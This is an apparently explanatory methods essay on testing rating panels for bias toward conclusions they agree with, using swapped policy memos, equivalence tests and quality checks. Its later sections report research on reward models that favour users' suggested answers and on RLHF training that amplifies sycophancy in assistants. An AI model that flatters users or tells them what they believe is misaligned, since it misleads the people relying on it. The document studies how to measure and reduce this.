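In one illustration, one reader accepts 80 per cent of sound arguments and 40 per cent of unsound ones, while another accepts 60 and 20 per cent. Both are equally good at telling sound arguments from unsound ones (d′ = 1.09), but the second is stricter. The students were likewise stricter about claims they disbelieved, but no better at judging whether the arguments were sound. Students who did well on questions from a law school admission test were better at the task overall, but their strictness depended on their beliefs about as much as other students'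 did.

Opponents may therefore catch more real flaws mainly because they object more to everything, including sound memos. This fits Edwards and Smith's results if the extra reading time goes into thinking of counterarguments instead of checking the reasoning. It also makes an opponent's complaint weak evidence that a memo is flawed.

Supporters could also miss a flaw because they trust their first interpretation, or their prior beliefs, too strongly. Otero and Kintsch's model in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* (1992) explains readers' failures this way. Many readers of brief paragraphs failed to notice that two statements contradicted each other. When later asked to recall the text, they often left out one or both statements, or explained the conflict away.

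Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues tested a related idea, that readers add supporting material from memory to arguments they agree with. After rating eight arguments, 112 Americans took a surprise test in which they saw ten statements about each argument and rated how sure they were that they had read each one. If the idea is right, people should be more likely to recognise statements they had read when they agree with them, and also more likely to think they had read statements they agree with but had never seen.

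Overall, beliefs had no clear effect on recognition, even though they had affected the quality ratings as usual. Only for inconsistent arguments were people slightly surer that they had read statements that fit their beliefs, whether or not they had. Confidence differed by 0.24 points on a six-point scale between the extremes of belief, about a sixth of the average difference between statements people had read and ones they hadn't. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues conclude that this kind of memory can't generally explain the agreement effect, and suggest that people rely on their beliefs when the memory task is hard. The small effect hints that readers fill in some gaps when a text is inconsistent. A memory test given after all the ratings may also miss steps that readers supplied while reading and then forgot.

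### Whether the gap carries over to sound advice

A score gap in a broken pair can be interpreted as a sign that the test has worked. If restrict-minded raters notice a weak step only when the memo recommends the sale, and permit-minded raters only when it recommends a ban, their scores depend on whether they agree with the recommendation. A panel that scores swapped memos this way will probably score real ones the same way, since real advice also has weak steps.

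The opposing argument is that the strain may exaggerate the gap. A competent adviser who recommended an irreversible sale would explain why ministers shouldn't wait. Opponents would then have one less fault to find, and part of the gap might disappear. In the table's last row, the strain adds 0.4 points to G. That is a real difference in how raters treated those two texts, but it would be wrong to predict the same difference for a memo without the strain.

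The evidence suggests that the gap carries over better than this argument implies. In both studies by Deans-Browne and colleagues, beliefs affected ratings of inconsistent and good arguments to about the same degree. Wolfe and Kurby's results also suggest this, because readers who are simply stricter with the other side will reject more of its sound arguments as well as its unsound ones. But neither study of inconsistent arguments had much power to detect a moderate difference. In the 2024 study, each participant rated only two inconsistent arguments.

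A self-contradicting argument also fails differently from a memo whose recommendation doesn't follow. It contains something each side likes, which may narrow the gap between their ratings.

A very bad text can narrow the gap too. The two readers in Wolfe and Kurby's illustration differ by 20 percentage points on both sound and unsound arguments. If an argument were so poor that the lenient reader accepted such arguments only 5 per cent of the time, the same difference in strictness would mean that the stricter reader accepted them about 1 per cent of the time. The gap would shrink to 4 points with no change in the readers' bias. A broken pair can therefore overstate or understate bias, and repairing it is safer than guessing at a correction.

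### Repairing the pair or dropping it

**Balanced evidence.** The export memo's problem is that only the sale has an irreversible harm. The writer can give the ban one too by adding that a buyer who turns to another supplier may never come back. Each version then has one sentence about irreversible harm that supports its advice and one that counts against it. But the memo becomes longer and less decisive, and if the two harms look equal, raters may reasonably ask why the adviser chose one option over the other.

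Putting opposing arguments side by side may not, by itself, do much to change how strongly raters favor their own side. In *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, Bardolph and Coulson (2017) had 124 students rate sets of six arguments about issues such as animal testing. Some sets supported one side, while others had three arguments for each side. Students rated arguments for their own side higher, by about the same amount in both kinds of set. But the students scored each argument separately, which is a different task from scoring a memo that weighs several considerations.

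If the evidence is close to the point where the advice should change, a small change in one finding can justify the opposite recommendation. Suppose the ministry values the sale at 40 units and the harm from a buyer catching up at 100. It should block the sale if selling raises the chance of catching up by more than 40 percentage points. A memo that estimates 45 points can coherently recommend restriction, and an otherwise identical memo that estimates 35 can coherently recommend the sale.

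The memo has to state the ministry's values, because raters may have their own. A rater who puts the harm at 150 would block the sale at anything above 27 points, and would think the permit memo's recommendation is wrong given its own estimate. Careful raters may also object that twenty cases can't distinguish 35 from 45. That objection is fair and would lower both scores. The larger problem is that a gap measured on close calls may differ from the gap for briefings with strong evidence.

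Undecided readers are the natural judges of whether a recommendation follows from the rest of the memo, because supporters may overlook a weak step in the reasoning and opponents may object to a sound memo. Wolfe and Kurby's second experiment included undecided readers, who were neither better nor worse than the others at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. They should be less one-sided in how strictly they judge, but a researcher shouldn't expect them to judge more accurately. They may also know too little about exports to notice a technical problem, so it helps to have a specialist check the memo separately.

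Each reader should see one version and mark any sentence that counts against the recommendation, which is more useful than an average score. Edwards and Smith checked that their arguments for the two sides were equally strong overall (3.53 and 3.57 on a seven-point scale). That is a sensible check for a version effect, but it would miss an inconsistency that opponents notice in both versions, because the averages would still match.

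The researcher needs a rule for dropping failed pairs before collecting any scores. For example, ten undecided readers could judge each version, and the researcher could drop a pair if three or more readers of either version said its recommendation didn't follow. If one version had a flaw that half of readers notice, the pair would pass only about 5 per cent of the time. If each reader wrongly objected to a sound version 10 per cent of the time, the rule would also discard about 14 per cent of good pairs. Screening 25 pairs this way takes 500 judgements, which may cost more than the test itself.

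Choosing which pairs to drop after seeing the gaps would be much worse. Suppose the true gap is 0.2 in every pair, and chance makes the measured gaps vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. A researcher who looks hardest for flaws in the pairs with the largest gaps, and drops the top 30 per cent as "incoherent", will report an average gap of about 0.05. The raters would seem almost unbiased, and every exclusion might sound reasonable, since a motivated reader can find some weakness in most memos.

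Even a fixed rule for dropping incoherent pairs can change what the test measures. Pairs on questions with well-known arguments may be dropped more often than pairs on technical questions, and they may also produce larger score gaps. The researcher should therefore publish the dropped pairs with the readers' objections. If most of the dropped pairs concern national security, the result is weak evidence of how the panel scores advice on that subject.

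## Testing whether a correction for agreement has worked

An organisation that finds a gap can try to remove it by warning or training its raters, hiding the conclusion from them, balancing the panel, or adjusting the scores afterwards. It should then run the placebo test again, because a correction that sounds fair can leave the gap unchanged or reverse it.

### Warning the raters

The easiest correction is an instruction. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested two in *Considering the opposite* (1984), using research on the death penalty, and Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias* (2017) gives the wording. The first was for participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror. The second, which did not mention fairness, was for them to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. For a rater, this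 means imagining the other half of a swapped pair. The second instruction reduced the bias more, perhaps because people told to be fair tend to think they already are.

*Simple Logic Warnings Improve Climate Argumentation Across Prior Beliefs and Political Identities* (2025) reports three preregistered studies of warnings about logic, with 3,000 participants in total. The researchers independently varied whether a climate argument's logic was strong or weak and which side the argument supported. Each side therefore had both strong and weak arguments, which let the researchers separate the effect of logic from the effect of agreement.

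In the first study, participants' prior beliefs influenced their judgements of an argument's strength more than the argument's logic or their party did. The second study set the arguments in a hostile partisan context to test whether attacks make people defend their own side. Participants instead relied less on their prior beliefs and marked down arguments they agreed with. In the third study, brief alerts that an argument might contain a fallacy made people better at telling weak arguments from strong ones, mainly by lowering their opinion of the weak ones. The effect was similar among climate sceptics and believers.

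A panel could easily adopt such alerts, but helping raters tell strong memos from weak ones doesn't necessarily reduce the effect of agreement. If a warning takes 0.4 points off every weak memo, whether or not the reader agrees with it, the rating gap stays the same. The second study suggests that the gap can also narrow because raters become harsher towards their own side, without judging the reasoning any better. A researcher therefore has to measure how both quality and agreement affect the scores.

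### Hiding the conclusion and balancing the panel

Raters can also score the reasoning before they see the conclusion. In Celniker's experiments, prior beliefs had less influence on ratings that people gave before learning a study's result. For the export memo, raters would score the comparison of ten permitted sales with ten blocked ones, and only then learn which buyers had advanced further. They would still have to judge afterwards whether the recommendation follows from the finding.

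The researcher should test the score that the panel finally reports, after its members have read everything and had the chance to change their minds. The first scores are given while the finding and the recommendation are hidden. Without these, the two versions of the short memo are identical, so any gap in the first scores is due to chance, however biased the raters are. With a longer briefing, whose explanations may reveal the conclusion, a gap in the first scores would suggest that raters had guessed it.

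Balancing the panel means choosing equal numbers of raters from each side of a question. This doesn't change any rater's bias, so G is still 0.7, but the two sides' biases cancel out in the panel's average if they are equally strong. The test is therefore whether the panel gives the two versions the same average score. If agreement adds 1.0 points to restrict-minded raters' scores and 0.4 to permit-minded raters' scores, a balanced panel will still score the restrict memo 0.3 higher. A panel balanced on exports may also be unbalanced on the next question.

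### The trap in subtraction

The last correction leaves the raters alone and adjusts their scores. If the estimated gap is Ĝ, the researcher subtracts Ĝ/2 from every congenial score and adds Ĝ/2 to every uncongenial one, which leaves

residual gap = G − Ĝ.

Ĝ can overstate the effect of agreement if it is estimated from ordinary memos, because memos that agree with the raters may also be better. Raters who know a subject often favour the option with the better case, and an adviser who recommends that option has better material to work with. Suppose that over a year, congenial memos score 1.0 points higher on average, but 0.3 points of that gap reflect better quality. The agreement effect is then only 0.7, so subtracting 1.0 leaves a residual gap of −0.3 and penalises advisers for agreeing with the raters.

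In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, where a user had suggested an answer. They kept only questions that each model got right without a suggestion. The models still favoured the user's suggestion in 24 to 63 per cent of cases when it was wrong, and in 60 to nearly 100 per cent when it was right. The researchers then tried to remove agreement by deleting the pattern of internal activity associated with it, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also losing agreement with right ones or doing other damage.

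The same paper shows a correction that overshot. Older reward models preferred long answers, so developers chose training data to remove that preference. Fein and colleagues gave the newer models correct solutions to school mathematics problems in a short form, averaging 171 words, and a padded form, averaging 477. Several of the models gave the padded solutions lower scores, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

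The two versions in a swapped pair are equally well reasoned, so a difference in quality can't inflate the estimate of rater bias. But a single correction can still be wrong for individual questions. If the gap is 1.0 on one question and 0.4 on another, subtracting the average of 0.7 from both leaves residuals of +0.3 and −0.3. These average to zero even though the ratings on both questions are still biased, so the researcher should report the residual for each question as well as the average.

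### Testing on new questions

If a researcher estimates a gap of 0.7 from twenty swapped pairs and subtracts 0.7 from the same scores, the remaining gap will be exactly zero, even if the 0.7 came from chance or from slogans the writer had left in the texts. If the agreement effect in the panel's usual work is only 0.5, the corrected scores will show no gap on the original twenty pairs but a gap of −0.2 on new ones.

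The test therefore needs pairs that played no part in the correction. The researcher has to set aside whole questions, not just half the ratings of each pair, because both halves share whatever is wrong with the texts. Fein and colleagues did this when they corrected reward models for length, fitting the correction on 293 prompts and testing it on 512 others, with 64 candidate answers to each. The average strength of the correlation between an answer's length and its reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

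A harder test applies the correction to a different kind of text. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rate a text out of five after the user had said they liked or disliked it. The text was identical in both cases, so any difference in the ratings came from the user's opinion. This closely resembles the swapped pair, except that the rater is a model and the opinion is someone else's. The researchers then trained three models on poems and mathematical solutions, with a penalty for sycophancy. The difference in ratings shrank on new poems and solutions, and also on arguments, which were not used in training.

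A gap remained even under strong penalties. Gaebler and colleagues attribute it partly to errors in their sycophancy scores, since a more sycophantic answer sometimes scored lower and escaped the penalty. Rating panels face a similar limit, because a researcher who records a rater's prior wrongly will adjust that rater's scores in the wrong direction.

### How small a residual is small enough

Suppose that after a correction the residual gap on new pairs is 0.15 points, with a standard error of 0.12 (about what 100 ratings per cell would give). This result would not show that the correction has worked. Although the gap isn't significantly different from zero, its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.09 to 0.39, and the data fit a gap of 0.3 exactly as well as they fit zero.

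Researchers often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. Hartman and Hidalgo (2018), in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, object to the same practice in placebo tests. An ordinary test starts by assuming no difference, so a researcher with little data passes more easily than one with a lot. Hartman and Hidalgo want researchers to start by assuming there is a problem and to collect enough evidence to reject that assumption.

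An equivalence test can check whether a correction for agreement has worked. Before collecting any scores, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest residual that wouldn't matter in practice. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, one to rule out a residual above the margin and one to rule out a residual below minus the margin. Both tests succeed if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the residual lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. The invented results below use a margin of 0.2 points.

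| Residual gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.14 | Negligible |
| 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.05 to 0.19 | Real but negligible |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | −0.05 to 0.35 | Undetermined |
| −0.30 | 0.07 | −0.42 to −0.18 | Over-corrected |

The standard error of a rating gap is σ/√n, with n ratings per cell. If the true residual is zero, an 80 per cent chance of passing the test requires

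n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × σ² / margin².

The first number comes from the 5 per cent significance level. The second is larger than the 0.84 in the earlier formula for detecting a gap because the test can fail on either side, and each side gets half of the 20 per cent chance of failure. With σ = 1.2 and a margin of 0.2, the test needs about 309 ratings per cell, or 1,236 in total.

Few corrections will leave a residual of exactly zero. If the true residual is 0.1, the same test needs about 890 ratings per cell, since it has to distinguish 0.1 from 0.2.

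The number of questions matters here as it does for G. If the residual has a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, the test needs at least 20 questions. It needs about 1,345 ratings per cell with 25 questions and about 500 with 50. Writing more pairs probably costs less than collecting more ratings.

The choice of margin needs to be justified as carefully as the result. Hartman and Hidalgo offer a default of 0.36 standard deviations for researchers who have no better basis for choosing, but here that would be 0.43 points, more than half of the original gap. Lakens suggests that researchers without a theoretical or practical benchmark use the smallest effect their sample can reliably test for. That suits a laboratory with a fixed budget better than an audit, because a panel with only 100 ratings per cell would be allowed a margin of 0.35. It is better to base the margin on how the organisation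 uses the scores. If memos that lead to different decisions typically differ by half a point, a residual of 0.2 could reverse some close comparisons but not most.

Hartman and Hidalgo also recommend reporting the smallest margin that the data support, so that readers can apply a stricter standard than the researcher's. For a residual of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.12, that margin is 0.35. Reporting that the gap is probably no larger than 0.35 describes the data more honestly than reporting that no significant gap was found.

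### Whether the scores still reflect quality

A panel can pass an equivalence test by giving every memo a 4. Raters who know the organisation is checking them for bias may move towards middle scores, which are hard to criticise. The models Gaebler and colleagues trained could likewise have closed their gap by giving every text three out of five. A small remaining gap is a good result only if sound advice still scores higher than poor advice.

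To check this, the researcher writes a weakened version of each memo with the same conclusion. The sound memo for restricting sales compares ten permitted sales with ten blocked ones. Its weakened version might report only that the buyers' industries advanced after ten permitted sales. A weakened memo for permitting sales would report only on ten blocked sales. Each question has four texts. The quality gap, Q, is the average score of the sound versions minus that of the weakened ones, across both conclusions and both sides.

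Suppose that G is 0.7 and Q is 1.0. If the organisation halves every score's distance from the midpoint, G falls to 0.35 and Q to 0.5. The rating gap looks half as bad, but the memos are still in the same order and G/Q is still 0.7. If the effects of agreement and quality add up, a sound memo that the rater disagrees with scores Q − G points higher than a weakened memo that the rater agrees with. This difference was 0.3 points before the change and is 0.15 after it. The two memos tie when G/Q is 1, and the weakened one scores higher when G/Q is above 1.

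| Correction (invented results) | G | Q | G/Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Halve all scores | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Raters retreat to the middle | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| A warning lowers weakened memos by 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Subtract 0.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Subtract 1.0 | −0.3 | 1.0 | −0.3 |

In the third row, agreement now counts for as much as quality does, but an audit that looked only at G would pass it because the gap has fallen by more than two thirds. In the fourth row, G hasn't changed, but agreement matters less relative to quality. Researchers should publish G and Q as well as their ratio, because the ratio alone doesn't show which one has changed.

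Q depends on how much the writer damages the weakened memos, so the ratio has no absolute meaning. It is useful for comparing scores before and after a correction, with the same quality difference between texts both times. The ratio also becomes erratic when Q is close to zero. It is steadier to set the margin as a share of Q, for example a fifth, and test whether G − 0.2Q is below zero and G + 0.2Q is above zero. When Q is 1.0, this gives the same margin of 0.2, but a correction that halves Q also halves the margin it has to meet.

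Fein and colleagues checked whether correcting their reward models for length, position and expressions of uncertainty had reduced the models' quality. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. This 0.8-point drop is more reassuring than their formal test, which showed only that the loss was less than 5 percentage points. They chose that margin to match the spread among the top five reward models on the benchmark, so a correction could move the best model down to about fifth place and still pass.

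### Small gaps in training data

A residual gap of 0.15 points would hardly matter to a minister with one memo to read. It can matter much more when the ratings train a model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such training makes an assistant agree more. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

Their analysis concerns users who have stated or implied a *false* belief. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects them. Raters compare one answer of each kind, and P is the proportion who prefer the one that agrees. For the most common type of reward model, the measure of the raters' bias is

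B = average of log [P / (1 − P)]

over all such pairs. A positive B doesn't simply mean that agreement wins most comparisons. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs and 1 per cent prefer it in a tenth, agreement wins 54 per cent of the time overall, but B is about −0.1. A few answers that raters strongly reject can outweigh many mild preferences.

Shapira and colleagues prove that the learned reward is higher on average for agreement than for correction exactly when B is above zero. This assumes unlimited data and a reward model whose formula can represent the raters' preferences. If the formula fits imperfectly, the result is still guaranteed if B exceeds ε / [δ(1 − δ)], where ε is the average error in the predicted proportions and all the true and predicted proportions lie between δ and 1 − δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, a B above about 0.11 is enough.

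The next step is what training does with that reward. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The change in how often the assistant agrees is

change = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)],

with the covariance and the average taken over the answers that the assistant gave before training. For weak training this is approximately

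β × Cov(A, r) = β × p(1 − p) × Δ,

where p is how often the assistant agreed at first and Δ is the average reward for agreement minus the average reward for correction. Agreement therefore rises if it earns more on average. It hardly moves if the assistant already corrects almost everyone, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. Strong training can behave differently, since a few agreeing answers with very high rewards may dominate even when correction earns more on average.

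The researchers also tested public reward models on factual questions, with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing answers received a higher average reward. The researchers then had an assistant produce several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, agreement became more common on prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

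Like the sycophancy research described earlier, this analysis concerns agreement with the *user*, not with the *rater's* own existing view. The two overlap when the rater shares the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this happens most when people rate answers to their own questions. They conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic assistants, but haven't tested this. If other people do the rating, they favour answers that agree with their own side, whatever the user thinks, and in a pool balanced between the two sides these biases cancel out.

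The formula still gives an estimate of the possible effect of a lopsided pool of raters. With σ = 1.2, a rater with a gap of 0.15 points would score the congenial version higher about 53.5 per cent of the time, so the log odds are 0.14. Suppose an assistant at first recommends restriction in half of its answers, the reward model learns the raters' preference exactly, and the recommendations do not differ in any other way that affects the reward.

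| Strength of training (β) | Balanced raters | 90% restrict-minded | All restrict-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 53% | 53% |
| 5 | 50% | 64% | 67% |
| 10 | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| 20 | 50% | 90% | 94% |

The cells show how often the assistant recommends restriction after training. Real training is messier, and a given β has no fixed meaning outside the model. But if training is strong and the raters lean one way, a gap that most audits would miss can raise the share of answers recommending restriction from half to nine in ten. An organisation that trains models on its ratings therefore needs a narrower margin than one that only reads them, and has more reason to balance its raters.

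Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction, which subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest sufficient penalty is

λ = max { 0, (1/β) × log (m₁ / m₀) },

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among agreeing and correcting answers before training. They prove that this stops training from increasing agreement while changing the trained assistant's behaviour as little as possible. If agreement adds a constant 0.14 to the reward, the penalty is 0.14. They haven't tried it themselves, but they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward did reduce sycophancy.

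Applying the penalty requires knowing which beliefs are false. An answer key is enough for factual questions, but the export decision doesn't have one, and penalising all agreement would repeat the mistake of subtracting 1.0 instead of 0.7. Gaebler and colleagues' method suits advice better. To score an answer for sycophancy, they compare it with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and penalise the change. An assistant that would have recommended restriction anyway is not penalised for recommending it to a minister who agrees.
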